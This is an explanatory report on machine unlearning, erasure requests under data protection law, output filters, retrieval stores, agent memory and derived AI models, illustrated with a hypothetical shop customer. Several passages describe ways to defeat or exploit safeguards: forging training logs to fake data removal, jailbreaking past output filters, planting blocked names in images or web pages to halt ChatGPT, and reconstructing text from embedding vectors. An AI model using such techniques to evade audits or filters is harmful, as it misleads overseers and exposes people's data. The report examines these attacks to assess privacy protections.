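|---|---|---|---|
| Marta's record (10) and another customer's (4) | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Two other customers' records (8 and 6) | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |

An auditor cannot tell from the final parameter of 3.5 which batch the shop used. A dishonest shop could train on Marta's record and later show the auditor a log that lists the second batch. It could then claim to have removed her data when it had not changed the model. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) found batches that produced nearly the same updates in real neural networks. They too concluded that a developer can make a checkable claim only about the procedure it followed.

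Their substitutions matched only approximately. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues (2023) worked out conditions under which no other batch can produce exactly the same parameters at a given step. All the saved states they examined met these conditions, including some that the earlier criteria had classed as forgeable. An auditor who insists on an exact match is therefore much harder to deceive than one who accepts small differences. But different chips and software can round numbers differently, so an exact match requires a tightly controlled setup like the one Abdullah X used to replay his training runs bit for bit.

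### What an audit can establish

If the shop retrained its assistant, an auditor could ask for the new training file, the code, the random seeds, the log of batches and the model states saved during training. The auditor could then search the file for Marta's message and repeat the run, which might take an hour for a small fine-tuning job. With a large base model, the auditor could repeat only selected stretches between saved states, preferably ones the developer could not predict. If the developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the file and log before the audit, the auditor can detect later changes, because altering even one record would change the fingerprint.

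*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more formal version. The developer produces a cryptographic proof that it trained the model on a particular dataset. When someone asks for deletion, the developer updates the model and proves that it removed the record correctly and that the record is not in the new dataset. The person can check these proofs without seeing anyone else's data. The team implemented the scheme for linear models and small neural networks, but the proofs take far too much computation for today's large language models.

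Both approaches apply only to the data and the model that the procedure covered. Even if a test proves that Marta's original message is gone, the support agent's reply, which repeats her details in other words, could remain. The shop could also have kept the old assistant, and customers could still be using it. To check for the old assistant, the auditor would have to compare the fingerprint of the deployed model with that of the audited one and search the shop's storage for earlier versions.

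If the shop adjusted the model with NPO instead, an audit could confirm that it ran NPO on the right texts with the stated settings, but not whether NPO had removed the information. The auditor would still need the kinds of test that Deeb and Roger or Shone and Dunlap used, and should look at individual records as well as averages. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found that commonly used membership tests overestimate the protection that unlearning provides. Tests tailored to each record were stronger, and some unlearning methods made certain forgotten records easier to detect while protecting others.

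What someone can check depends on their access:

| Access | What a check can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The public chat, which is all Marta has | The assistant still reveals her details | Whether other prompts would bring them out |
| The model's probabilities, her message and comparable unseen texts | Her message scores higher than chance would explain | Whether an ordinary score means that no trace remains |
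| The parameters | Retraining or internal changes bring her details back | Whether a different attack would succeed |
| Training files, logs and saved states | The listed data and code produce this model | Whether the shop kept other copies or missed texts about her |

Marta can prove little on her own. Even if the assistant reveals something, it might have inferred or invented that information. She could have put a unique made-up phrase in her message and asked about it later, but a single phrase may leave too little trace to find, and the shop could block the phrase. It would be more useful to ask the shop whether it retrained or adjusted the model, which texts it removed, what it compared the result with, and whether it tested the version now in use. She would need an auditor or regulator with access to the shop's records to check the answers.

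## Leaving the model unchanged: exclusion from future training and output filters

Organisations that receive an erasure request usually leave the trained model as it is, because retraining is expensive and unlearning is hard to verify. They keep the person's data out of later training runs, and they may also filter the current model's answers. In *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, Kota, a product manager at Microsoft, calls the first measure prospective exclusion. Kota says privacy teams already do this by deleting the source data everywhere and leaving the person out of future training runs, fine-tuning jobs and feedback loops.

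### Keeping a record out of the next run

Suppose the shop trained its assistant in April and plans to train the next version in October. When Marta's request arrives on 1 June, the shop has four things to do before October:

1. Find her texts. The training file has no customer numbers, so the engineers search it for her name, email address, street and the date of her operation, and someone reads the matches. The support agent's reply and Marta's follow-up message belong in the results too.
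2. Delete those texts from the file and from every copy of it, including the version already split into tokens and any collection of rated answers that quotes them.
3. Put her customer number on an exclusion list. The program that exports chats for October must check this list before it strips out the customer numbers, because afterwards it can't tell which chats are hers.
4. Search the finished October file for her details once more, and keep the result with a cryptographic fingerprint of the file for an auditor.

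This is much harder for a developer that collects text from the web. It has no customer numbers, and a name may not identify a single person. *Response by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership* (2024), from a think tank at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, gives the example of finding one particular "John Smith" among all those online. An index of people would make such searches easier, but it would also turn unsorted text into a file on millions of individuals.

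Deleted web text can also return to the collection. If a developer deletes Marta's old forum post, its software may later download the post again. The developer could store the post's address and skip it in future, but this would miss copies on other sites. Storing a fingerprint of the text would catch exact copies, but not those in which even one character had changed. Some developers clean the whole collection without waiting for requests, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal identifiers from its training sets "wherever possible". Removing Marta's name would still leave the street and the operation in the post.

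Kota writes that exclusion, unlike unlearning, "can be guaranteed and audited today". This is true only of texts that someone has found. An auditor can confirm that the October file doesn't contain Marta's message, but can't confirm that the engineers recognised every message about her.

### What the current model keeps

Companies that let users opt out of training generally say that the opt-out applies only to future training. LinkedIn told users in 2024 that opting out "does not affect training that has already taken place", according to Fortune (2024). Windows Latest (2025) found the same statement, and its writer's American account had the training setting on by default.

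Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* is more precise. If a user of Claude, the company's chatbot, turns the setting off, Anthropic stops using their new and stored chats in future training runs. The data stay in models it has already trained and in any training "that has already started". If someone opts out on the second day of a three-month run, their chats will therefore stay in the resulting model for as long as Anthropic uses it. Anthropic may also still use chats flagged by its safety systems in training for safety purposes.

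An objection is therefore most effective before training begins. In a statement about LinkedIn, updated in September 2025, the ICO (2024) said that companies should give users a clear and simple way to object before they start using the data. By then, LinkedIn had simplified its opt-out and given people longer to use it. Ireland's data protection authority, the DPC, required the company to report, within five months of starting to use the data, on how well its safeguards worked.

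Exclusion can fail even in the next model, depending on where its training starts. In the toy model with one parameter, Marta's record of 10 and the next customer's 4 gave a value of 4.5, compared with 2 without Marta. Suppose the shop excludes her in October but continues training the April model, and every new record is 6:

| | April model | After one new record | After five new records |
|---|---|---|---|
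| April model trained with Marta | 4.5 | 5.25 | 5.95 |
| April model trained without Marta | 2 | 4 | 5.88 |

Her influence halves with each record but never reaches zero. A real model may also retain a memorised detail that further training has only suppressed, as the experiments on recovered knowledge showed. The shop should therefore start the October run from the base model it bought, as it was before the shop trained it on her chat.

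Kota argues that retraining earlier would do little for one person's privacy if the training was lawful, the request comes from a single person, and tests show that the model does not memorise or leak data. The person's influence is then "already diluted across billions of parameters". If any of these conditions fails, Kota would consider a planned retraining.

The argument depends mostly on the third condition, which is also the hardest to establish, because a test that extracts no data doesn't prove that the model contains none. Dilution is also a weak argument for the records that matter most. A typical message may leave hardly any trace, but a model can reproduce a memorised phone number in full, however many parameters it has. Kota acknowledges that models memorise specific examples and that no regulator has yet tested this position in an enforcement case.

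The April model keeps whatever it learned from Marta's data until the shop retires it. That will be four months if the October version replaces it on time and the shop deletes the old file, or longer if the engineers keep the April version in case the new one has problems.

### Checks before and after the model

Filters are software outside such a model, meant to protect people while the model is in use. The ICO's *Generative AI fourth call for evidence* (2024) defines input filters as techniques that detect and amend particular prompts, and output filters as techniques that do the same to a model's answers.

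An input filter at the shop might refuse any question containing "Marta Lind". It would block a stranger who asks what operation she had, but not one who asks about the customer on her street who bought a knee brace after surgery. It would also block Marta when she gives her name to ask about a delivery.

An output filter checks the model's draft reply, so it can catch her name even if the question didn't contain it. The shop could narrow the rule to block only replies that mention both "Marta Lind" and "knee". A reply about "Ms Lind's joint surgery" would then get through, and one in Swedish might too.

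Instead of listing every wording, the shop could use a classifier, a second model trained to recognise health information about a named person. Bogen and colleagues note that such filters vary in precision and accuracy. When the information is rare, most of the replies that even a good filter blocks can be harmless. Suppose the assistant writes a million replies a month and 20 of them reveal someone's health details. A classifier that catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks one in a thousand harmless replies would catch 19 and block about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of the replies it blocked would be harmless.

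The shop can also put an instruction in the system prompt, the text that a developer adds to every conversation before the user's question. Bogen and colleagues call such instructions generally imprecise and say they may or may not work. An instruction never to discuss Marta Lind's knee operation would put that fact into every user's conversation, and a stranger might get the model to repeat it. A general rule against revealing customers' health details avoids this, but the model must then recognise such details by itself.

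Trained refusals look similar to output filters to the user. OpenAI says it trains its models to decline requests for certain private information about individuals, even if the information is public. This training changes the model's parameters, so it is closer to what researchers call approximate unlearning than to a filter.

### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT would not write the name David Mayer. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024), it broke off partway through an answer, deleted the text already displayed and showed an error message. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that the chat also ended when a user typed the name anywhere in a prompt or asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. An input filter for the ordinary spelling would have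 missed the reversed name, which suggests that OpenAI was also checking the output.

Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. It traces the filter to Hood, an Australian mayor. According to Fortune (2023), ChatGPT had listed him among those found guilty in a bribery case, but his lawyers said he was the one who had reported the bribes. Hood threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days. The company agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements. Turley, an American law professor, had complained that month that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment accusation against him and cited a newspaper article that didn't exist.

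The reasons for blocking the other names are less certain. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* points out that Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using the right to be forgotten to get his data out of ChatGPT, and infers that OpenAI answered his request by blocking his name. Techdirt also accused Ars Technica of presenting speculation as knowledge. The Ars Technica reporter replied in the comments that OpenAI knew of his reporting and had not disputed it. Zittrain, a Harvard professor who has lectured on the right to be forgotten, said he had never asked for a block. OpenAI did not comment on individual cases, so the episode is better evidence of what a name filter does than of how the company handled erasure requests in general.

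The filter could not distinguish between people named David Mayer. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher whose class list ChatGPT would refuse to sort because a pupil had that name. Anyone called David Mayer would have had the same trouble with their own letters. Reuben Binns, an Oxford professor, told The Wall Street Journal that this was a basic difficulty for data protection, because many people share a name and the system needs a way to tell them apart.

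One David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester, had already suffered because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used his name as an alias. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) describes how this blocked his travel, payments and academic correspondence until he died in 2023, aged 94. OpenAI would not say whether his case was connected to the filter that stopped ChatGPT from saying the name. It said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and it lifted the block within days.

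A block also harms the person it is meant to protect if it removes true statements along with false ones. Turley told The New York Times that it was chilling for academics to be falsely accused and then "effectively erased", and he told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him. Other people can also exploit a block. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, stopped a ChatGPT session with an image of an equation that contained the name David Mayer in barely legible type. A website owner could keep ChatGPT from processing a page by adding a blocked name to it.

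Blocking a single false detail would do less damage than blocking a name, but it may be harder. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving a wrong date of birth for him. OpenAI said this was impossible, according to a complaint described by Fortune (2024).

### Asking for a filter

In 2023 the Italian regulator ordered OpenAI to let both users and non-users request changes to information that ChatGPT generated about them, as ITPro reports in *ChatGPT needs ‘right to be forgotten’ tools to survive, Italian regulators demand*. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes the current procedure. OpenAI treats an "erasure" request as a request to stop information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses, which Bogen and colleagues call suppression.

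The person must supply the details that appear, links to the ChatGPT conversations containing them, reasons for removal and proof of identity. OpenAI then weighs the person's privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest, and may refuse the request. It considers, for instance, whether the person has a public role, how old and sensitive the information is, and whether it dates from their childhood. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* adds that the company will consider requests about inaccurate answers in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models".

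This procedure suits someone like Hood, whose constituents told him what ChatGPT was saying. Marta would find it harder to use, because she might never hear that the model had revealed her operation to a stranger, and she couldn't provide a link to a conversation she hadn't seen.

### What the controller has to keep

A filter can recognise Marta's details only if it has something to compare them with. Bogen and colleagues point out that an operator may therefore have to keep the information it wants to suppress. Facebook met the same problem when it tried to stop the spread of intimate images shared without consent. It asked the people affected to upload the images so that it could recognise and remove copies.

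How much the shop must keep depends on the measure:

| Measure | What it stores about Marta |
|---|---|
| Exclusion from future training | Her customer number, possibly a coded email address |
| Block on her name | Her name |
| Block on her name together with a detail | Her name and the fact of her knee operation |
| Instruction about her in the system prompt | Her name and whatever the instruction forbids |
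| Classifier for health details in general | Nothing about her in particular |

The better the filter distinguishes this Marta Lind from other people with the same name, the more information about her it has to contain. The shop could store her name in coded form, encode each pair of words in a draft reply in the same way and look for a match. This avoids storing the name in readable form, but it misses misspellings, and anyone who obtains the list can encode "Marta Lind" and check whether she is on it. The coded name is still personal data, for the same reason that an entry on a marketing suppression list is.

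The shop needs to protect this list at least as well as the original chats, because it names only people who wanted privacy, next to the facts they wanted to hide. OpenAI also keeps an audit record of each erasure request so it can show that it complied.

### The ICO's consultation

In May 2024 the ICO asked whether input and output filters were enough to uphold people's rights over their data. It also invited evidence on how well filters work and on alternatives, especially machine unlearning. The results are in the ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*.

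The ICO received 28 responses, six through its survey and 22 by email. The creative industries sent 11 and industry groups four, while technology, insurance and civil society sent three each. Three respondents said they were members of the public. Three of the six survey respondents agreed with the ICO's initial analysis.

Developers and industry groups mostly argued that retraining a model to erase someone's influence was impractical or technically infeasible. They wanted to handle erasure and correction in the application that people use, especially with output filters. One large developer thought the companies deploying a model should bear most of the responsibility. CIPL asked the ICO to specify how effective deletion must be, since unlearning can be more or less complete.

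Civil society groups doubted that filters worked, because users can get round them with carefully written prompts (jailbreaking). They accepted that new technology may need new ways of respecting people's rights, but did not accept untested ones. They argued that a model was unlawful if its developer could not uphold those rights, and that the developer had to retrain it on compliant data.

The ICO came closer to the second view, concluding that filters "may not be sufficient" because the data stays in the model. Organisations need a way to fulfil requests about the training data and, if the model contains personal data, about the model too. Without effective tools for this, their processing may be unlawful, depending on its legal basis. The ICO also warned developers not to use Article 11, which covers data whose subject the controller cannot identify, to avoid fulfilling requests. They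 must judge each request separately and let the person supply details that would help to find the data.

The ICO had asked for tested and verifiable methods, but it received no "clear and verifiable evidence" from developers or the wider industry, and what it was told about unlearning was mainly theoretical. It had only 28 responses, more than a third of them from the creative industries, whose main dispute with AI developers is about creators' work, but its criticism concerns the lack of evidence rather than the number of responses. The ICO said that filters "may not be sufficient", so a filter could still be enough in some cases, and it did not set the standard of deletion that CIPL wanted. Other regulators, including France's, have been more willing to consider filters, and Leiden Law Blog observes that AI companies seem to have adopted them in practice.

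### Two aims that do not secure each other

The ICO's objection rests on the distinction between removing data's influence on a model's parameters and suppressing what the system shows its users. Bogen and colleagues, who develop this distinction most fully, argue that achieving one does not achieve the other.

Suppression is not a substitute for removal because the information may remain in the parameters and affect the outputs. If Marta objects that the shop trained a model on her health data without her consent, a filter doesn't resolve her complaint, however well it works. Retraining the model without her message would resolve it, even if the new model could still infer something about her from data the shop was entitled to use.

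Removing data also does not guarantee that a model will stop producing similar content, because the model can combine what it has learned from other data. For example, the developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, trained it only on openly licensed pictures, so its training data contained no unlicensed copies of Mickey Mouse. It could still draw something very like him because it had learned from people's holiday photographs.

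Users can also supply the missing information. Suppose the shop has retrained its assistant without Marta's chat, and a stranger asks about a customer her age who ordered a certain brace in the week after an operation. The assistant has learned from similar customers and may correctly infer that she had knee surgery, even though no record of hers is left to remove. Bogen and colleagues suggest that the operator can delete such an inference if the system has stored it as new data. If the model can merely draw the inference, they suggest that suppressing the answer is more appropriate.

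Excluding data from training and filtering outputs both require deciding which material a request covers. Someone who asks a developer to remove photographs of them from a training set might mean only portraits, or also family pictures and pictures in which they walk past in the background. Removing only the portraits leaves other images of the person in the set, but removing every picture they appear in also removes other people's data. Bogen and colleagues conclude that regulators should ask whether a company made reasonable efforts, rather than expect a perfect result.

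Many of the researchers worked for Google or Microsoft, which would benefit from a lenient standard. But their argument doesn't consistently favour developers, because if it is right, a company that installs a filter cannot claim to have deleted anything. The argument is mainly conceptual, supported by examples, so it shows that each aim can fail while the other is met, but not how often that happens.

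### Is a filtered model beyond use?

Even if a filter doesn't delete Marta's data, it might put the data beyond use. But the ICO wrote its four conditions for this in 2012 with stored files in mind, and a model in daily use fits them poorly. The European Commission has since proposed something similar for certain data in AI systems.

The first condition rules out using the data in a way that affects the person or, as Out-Law News quotes it, "to inform any decision in respect of any individual". The assistant still calculates its replies with parameters that Marta's message helped to set, because the filter only checks finished replies. But telling another customer how to wash a brace doesn't affect Marta, so a shop could argue that it meets the condition as long as the filter works. This argument is weaker if the assistant decides who gets a refund, because the wording covers decisions about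 anyone. A model in service fails the Australian version, which forbids any use of the data.

The second condition is that no other organisation gets access to the data. Outsiders can send questions to a hosted model but cannot copy its parameters, so meeting this condition depends on whether the filter covers every route to the model. OpenAI's name filter did not cover them all. Ars Technica found that the blocked names caused no problems in the company's API, which other businesses use to build on its models.

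A model with public weights does not meet this condition. The developer can filter outputs in its own chat service, but people who download the parameters get the model without the filter. Bogen and colleagues note that an open-weight model cannot include such safeguards by itself, so everyone who builds a system on it would have to add their own. Those who want the data can leave the filter out and examine the parameters directly.

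The third condition is security, which the shop can partly meet with ordinary measures, such as encrypting the model file, limiting access to a few engineers and logging what they do. But unlike the shop's old backups, the assistant is open to questions from strangers, so the assistant's security also depends on how well the filter withstands jailbreaking. The shop would have to test this again whenever it changed the model or the filter.

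Under the fourth condition, the shop must commit to deleting the data once that becomes possible. The shop can already do this for its own assistant by repeating the fine-tuning without her message, which might take an hour, so it doesn't need to keep the April model until October. The developer of a large base model has a stronger reason to delay. It could promise to retire the model by a certain date and delete all its copies, and an auditor could check whether it had done so. A developer that has published the weights can't make that promise, because it doesn't control the copies other people hold.

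A model that the shop has taken out of service could pass all four tests. If the engineers still have the April version in October only because they can't yet delete it, and they store it securely and let nobody run it, it is in much the same position as an old backup.

### When a filter protects better

Marta may care less about the parameters than about what strangers can learn about her. Bogen and colleagues think suppression is often what people really want, and in several respects a filter serves that purpose better than removal.

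An output filter can start working on the day a person asks for it, whereas exclusion from future training has no effect until a new model is released. A filter can also block statements about the person whether the model memorised them, guessed them correctly or made them up. Removing training data would not obviously have helped Brian Hood, because ChatGPT's story about him was false. A filter leaves the model's knowledge of other subjects intact. The operator can also undo a mistaken filter quickly, as OpenAI did after ChatGPT blocked the name David Mayer, while repairing a badly adjusted model takes much longer.

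How well a filter compares with removing the data from the model depends on who is using the model. Most customers ask ordinary questions, and even a simple filter may prevent nearly every disclosure to them. A determined attacker will try other wordings and other languages. A filter also stops protecting anyone once somebody switches it off, moves the model to a new product or steals the parameters. Removing the data would still protect people in all of these cases.

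A conspicuous block can attract attention. Within days of the first reports about David Mayer, social media users had compiled a list of blocked names and begun to speculate about what each person was hiding. The shop's assistant should therefore not stop with an error when Marta's name comes up. It could instead refuse every question about a named customer's health in the same way. The refusals would not reveal who had asked for erasure, and the shop would not have to keep a record of Marta's operation in a filter.

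The two measures work best together, since the filter covers the months before the old model is retired and exclusion keeps Marta's chat out of the next one. In October the shop will have to decide whether to keep any filter entry that names her. Deleting the entry would remove some of the last data the shop holds about her, but the new model might still guess or make up something about her knee, even without having trained on her chat, and the entry would guard against that. The shop could ask Marta which she prefers.

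## Copies outside the original model: search indexes, assistant memory and derived models

Retraining the assistant removes the influence of Marta's message from its parameters, but the assistant can also answer from text supplied with a question. Many companies connect a language model to a store of documents. For each question, a program searches the store and adds the best matches to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the store contains Marta's support case, an answer to a stranger can include details about her knee even if the model was trained without her message.

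### Documents and their vectors

Bavaria's data protection commissioner, the BayLfD, describes how a company prepares such a store. The company splits each document into short passages, or chunks. An embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the company saves the vectors in a vector database. When a customer asks a question, the same model converts the question into a vector. The database finds the closest stored vectors, and the program adds the matching chunks to the prompt.

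Deletion is possible here because each chunk is a separate item that the shop can find and remove. The CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) lists RAG among the special cases in which a controller can technically carry out such requests. Some researchers have designed models that look facts up in an external database instead of storing them in their parameters. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) reports that after 12,228 deletions from such a database, the parameters supplied the deleted answer only 0.11% of the time. Nearly all the remaining correct answers came from other entries in the database. An ordinary model may still give the answer after a deletion, because its training data may have included the same documents.

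Deleting the chunk isn't enough, because the system makes further copies. Xu and colleagues follow the data in their survey from document to chunks, vectors, search index and cache, a store of recent results that saves computation. In their example, a person's old address passes from a record into a profile summary and then into a cached reply. They call it "split forgetting" when deletion succeeds in one place but another still reveals the information. For Marta's support case, the shop has to deal with each place separately:

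| Where her details are | What the shop does | How it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, including old versions | Deletes or redacts them | Searches for her name, street and date of surgery |
| Chunks and summaries | Deletes them, or rewrites those that also cover other customers | Searches neighbouring chunks, which often overlap |
| Vectors and index | Deletes the vectors and rebuilds the index | Examines the files on disk as well as the search results |
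| Cached replies | Clears them | Repeats earlier questions in new words |
| Snapshots of the store | Lets them expire, and repeats the erasure after any restoration | Tests the restored system before customers use it |

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested an attack that turns vectors back into text, which a shop that keeps its vectors might assume is impossible. One model guesses the text behind a vector. A second model compares the vector of that guess with the target and revises the guess, up to five times. The attacker has to know which embedding model produced the target vector and be able to use that model.

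They tried the attack on 800 short texts in each of five categories. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, it recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing. The health prompts were 60 to 80 characters long and often began with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which may have made them easier to recover. Marta's message is longer and less predictable, but an attacker could learn that she had an operation without recovering every word.

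### Deleted vectors that stay on disk

Many vector databases only mark a vector as deleted, because removing it would disturb the network of links that makes searching fast. In *Ghost Vectors* (2026), Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues stored 5,000 records in each of three common systems and deleted a tenth of them. ChromaDB's searches no longer returned the deleted records, but the team read all 500 vectors back from its index file. The FAISS index type they used has no delete function. They could not extract vectors from Weaviate, whose files grew slightly after the deletion.

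The researchers then ran a similar attack on deleted vectors from 98 biographies of living people and recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places. Some of these details might have come from similar records that were still live, so the researchers also tested 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere else. They recovered at least one name or place from nine of them. The attack recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes full of doctors' shorthand. The attacker also needs the database files, for instance from a stolen backup.

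The deleted vectors remain until the operator rebuilds the index, as the survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) points out. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the vectors and destroying the key when someone asks for erasure, which took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors. They found that deleting a key from an ordinary SQLite database can leave it recoverable from the disk, a weakness this method also has when used for backups.

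### What an assistant writes down

Some assistants keep notes about their users. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, distinguish this memory from what a model learned in training and from the text of the current conversation. A program adds the saved notes to the prompt, so the assistant can seem to remember someone without any change to the model's parameters. The notes are usually kept in ordinary searchable storage, so a company can delete them much as it deletes other records.

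The notes can also contain conclusions the user never stated. In Loomba and Leong's example, someone with a gluten allergy asks an assistant to find a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the assistant records that the user's allergy is gone. California's privacy law counts inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information. If the shop's assistant noted "recovering from knee surgery" after Marta's chat, that note is her data too, and so is any profile a program later compiles from it.

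Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what remains when a system deletes only the original message in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*. They hid random codes, such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829, in 50 chat histories and had the system save both the messages and summaries of their key facts. After they deleted the messages, two models still revealed the codes in 21% and 22% of cases. Rewriting the summaries from the cleaned text, deleting them or blacking out the code reduced both rates to zero. The rate could be much higher for information like Marta's, because a summary of key facts often omits a meaningless code but would probably include an operation.

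*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) added a comparison with agents that had never received the secret. An agent is a model that carries out tasks in several steps, often with memory and tools. After the original message was gone, one direct question recovered the secret in 68% of 200 cases, and never from the comparison agents. The saved summary repeated the messages word for word, so it usually still contained the whole secret. In a quarter of the cases, the secret was split across separate messages, and the model recovered none of these. The 68% therefore mostly reflects how readily the model repeated what was in the saved summary.

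In a second experiment, which is more worrying for the shop, the team split every secret into three labelled parts, stored the parts in separate records and supplied a rule for combining them. Three models put the secret back together in 62% to 99% of cases. Information in the assistant's notes could be split in a similar way. A search for "knee operation" would miss one note that mentions surgery and another that mentions a sore left knee.

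Recovery fell to zero when the team removed or rebuilt every summary whose recorded sources included the deleted message. This worked because the system had a complete record of sources, which few real systems can guarantee. Tests can also miss leaks. Two of the models initially scored zero because the scoring program did not accept the format of their replies, about three quarters of which contained the secret.

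Pictures make it harder to trace sources. *MemLeak* (2026) tested agents that store both images and text. Deleting everything linked to a fact reduced leakage from 48.7% to 12.0%, and having a second model search the remaining images for clues reduced it to 2.0%. But that model flagged 21% of the images for removal, so a user who wants one fact erased might lose many unrelated pictures.

### How a forgotten fact returns

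An assistant's memory and its model's parameters can each restore information deleted from the other. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "backflow". Suppose the shop deletes its notes about Marta but keeps using the April model. The model mentions her operation in a new chat, and the memory program saves the reply as a new note. If the shop exports that chat for the October training run, the operation also gets into the next model.

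Xu and colleagues describe a system that keeps a graph linking each note to its sources. When someone asks for erasure, the system blocks the original records from retrieval, deletes the notes that depend only on them, and marks notes that also have other sources as outdated. It then adjusts the model's parameters, so that the adjustment doesn't draw on the erased notes. In one test, the system no longer retrieved any of the deleted memories. In another, a membership inference score fell from 0.637 to 0.552, where 0.5 is chance, but the model still answered 73% of the questions it was meant to forget correctly. These were medical questions, so general knowledge may explain many of the answers, but clearing the memory doesn't by itself show that the model has forgotten the data.

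Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, tried to measure directly whether forgotten facts return. They used three unlearning methods to make two models forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, then connected each model to a memory. The score on questions about the forgotten authors rose in five of the six cases, in one from 16.8% to 30.1%. They conclude that memory can restore removed answers, but according to a caption in the paper, the memory contained no record of the forgotten authors. Its notes about other authors may have helped the model retrieve information left in its parameters. They may instead have shown the model how to phrase an answer, which could raise the score because it counts shared words.

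Their web search test is also hard to interpret because the models used the search tool badly. With the tool, scores fell for both forgotten and retained authors, and one model left up to 58% of its answers blank. The test is therefore weak evidence about models that search well. If Marta's old forum post is still online, a competent assistant with web access can find and quote it, however thoroughly the developer has removed it from the model's parameters.

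The CNIL warns that someone who sees such an answer may wrongly conclude that the model contains their data. Where the data is held determines who has to act. The person should ask whichever company added the knowledge base, whether that is the system's supplier or another company. The shop can find the source by repeating a question with retrieval, memory and web search switched on one at a time. An answer that appears only with web search on probably came from a web page.

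### Models made from other models

Developers often make new models from existing ones. They train a model further, merge it with another by combining their parameters, compress it or train a new model to imitate its outputs. The CNIL describes such changes as very common among openly published models. The toy model shows what the results inherit. Its parameter was 4.5 after training with Marta's record and would have been 2 without it:

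| New model | Made from the model with Marta (4.5) | Made from the model without her (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained further on one record of 6 | 5.25 | 4 |
| Averaged with another model, whose parameter is 3 | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| Compressed by rounding down to a whole number | 4 | 2 |
| Imitation: starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the original three times | 3.94 | 1.75 |

Her record makes a difference in every row. A real derived model may have lost a particular detail, and a model that imitates the original inherits only what the original's outputs reveal, but the owner can't assume that her data are gone.

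Correcting the original doesn't change any of these models, and their owners can't fix them by applying the same correction. In the toy model, the correction subtracts 2.5. Subtracting 2.5 from the further-trained model gives 2.75 instead of 4, and subtracting it from the merged model gives 1.25 instead of 2.5. Each owner has to start from the corrected original and repeat its own step, which it can do only if it has kept its data and settings.

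Grasshoff and colleagues call derived models that nobody can properly trace "models in the dark". In their simplified supply chain, a data provider collects the data, and a developer prepares them and trains a model. A distributor passes the model on, a host runs it as a service, and users send it questions. The distributor and the host may both train it further on their own data, and users' questions and the model's answers may also be used for training. Real chains can branch, merge and loop. A model that learns continually adds to the problem, because each version depends on all the earlier ones.

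Companies in such a chain typically know only the participants they deal with directly. The shop knows which host it pays, and the host knows where it got the model, but the original developer may never hear of either. Marta knows even less, because she sees only the shop's chat window.

### Asking one company at a time

Suppose a developer trained a base model on data that included Marta's forum post. A second company merged that model with another, a host compressed the merged model, and the shop rents the compressed version from the host. If Marta asks the shop to erase her data, it can truthfully reply that its own training file contains nothing about her. If she asks the original developer, it may correct its own model while the shop keeps using the old merged one.

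The right of access partly solves this problem. The CNIL says that when someone asks about a model that contains personal data, the controller should, where applicable, tell them who has received the model and, if another company designed it, where it came from. Marta could use each answer to find the next company. With four companies in the chain, the search would take about four months if each replied within the normal one-month limit, and up to a year if each used the two-month extension. It might end early if a company says it can't identify her in its model.

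### The duties to tell others

Under Article 19 of the GDPR, a controller that erases Marta's data must tell each recipient of the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If she asks, it must also tell her who the recipients are. If the controller has made the data public, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to inform other controllers that she wants them to erase any links to the data and any copies.

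Grasshoff and colleagues apply these duties to models according to how the developer releases them:

| How others get the model | Duty | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| They send questions to the developer's own servers | No copy of the model to follow up | Replace the model in one place |
| The developer gives copies to selected companies | Article 19 | Tell each company and, in the CNIL's view, send an updated version |
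| Anyone can download it | Article 17(2) | Take reasonable steps to inform the controllers that use it |

The duties apply only if the model contains personal data. They also require the developer only to pass on the request, so sending a notice doesn't prove that the recipient has erased anything. Article 17(2) covers only erasure, so if the developer corrects a false statement about Marta in a public model, it has no equivalent duty to inform everyone who downloaded the earlier version.

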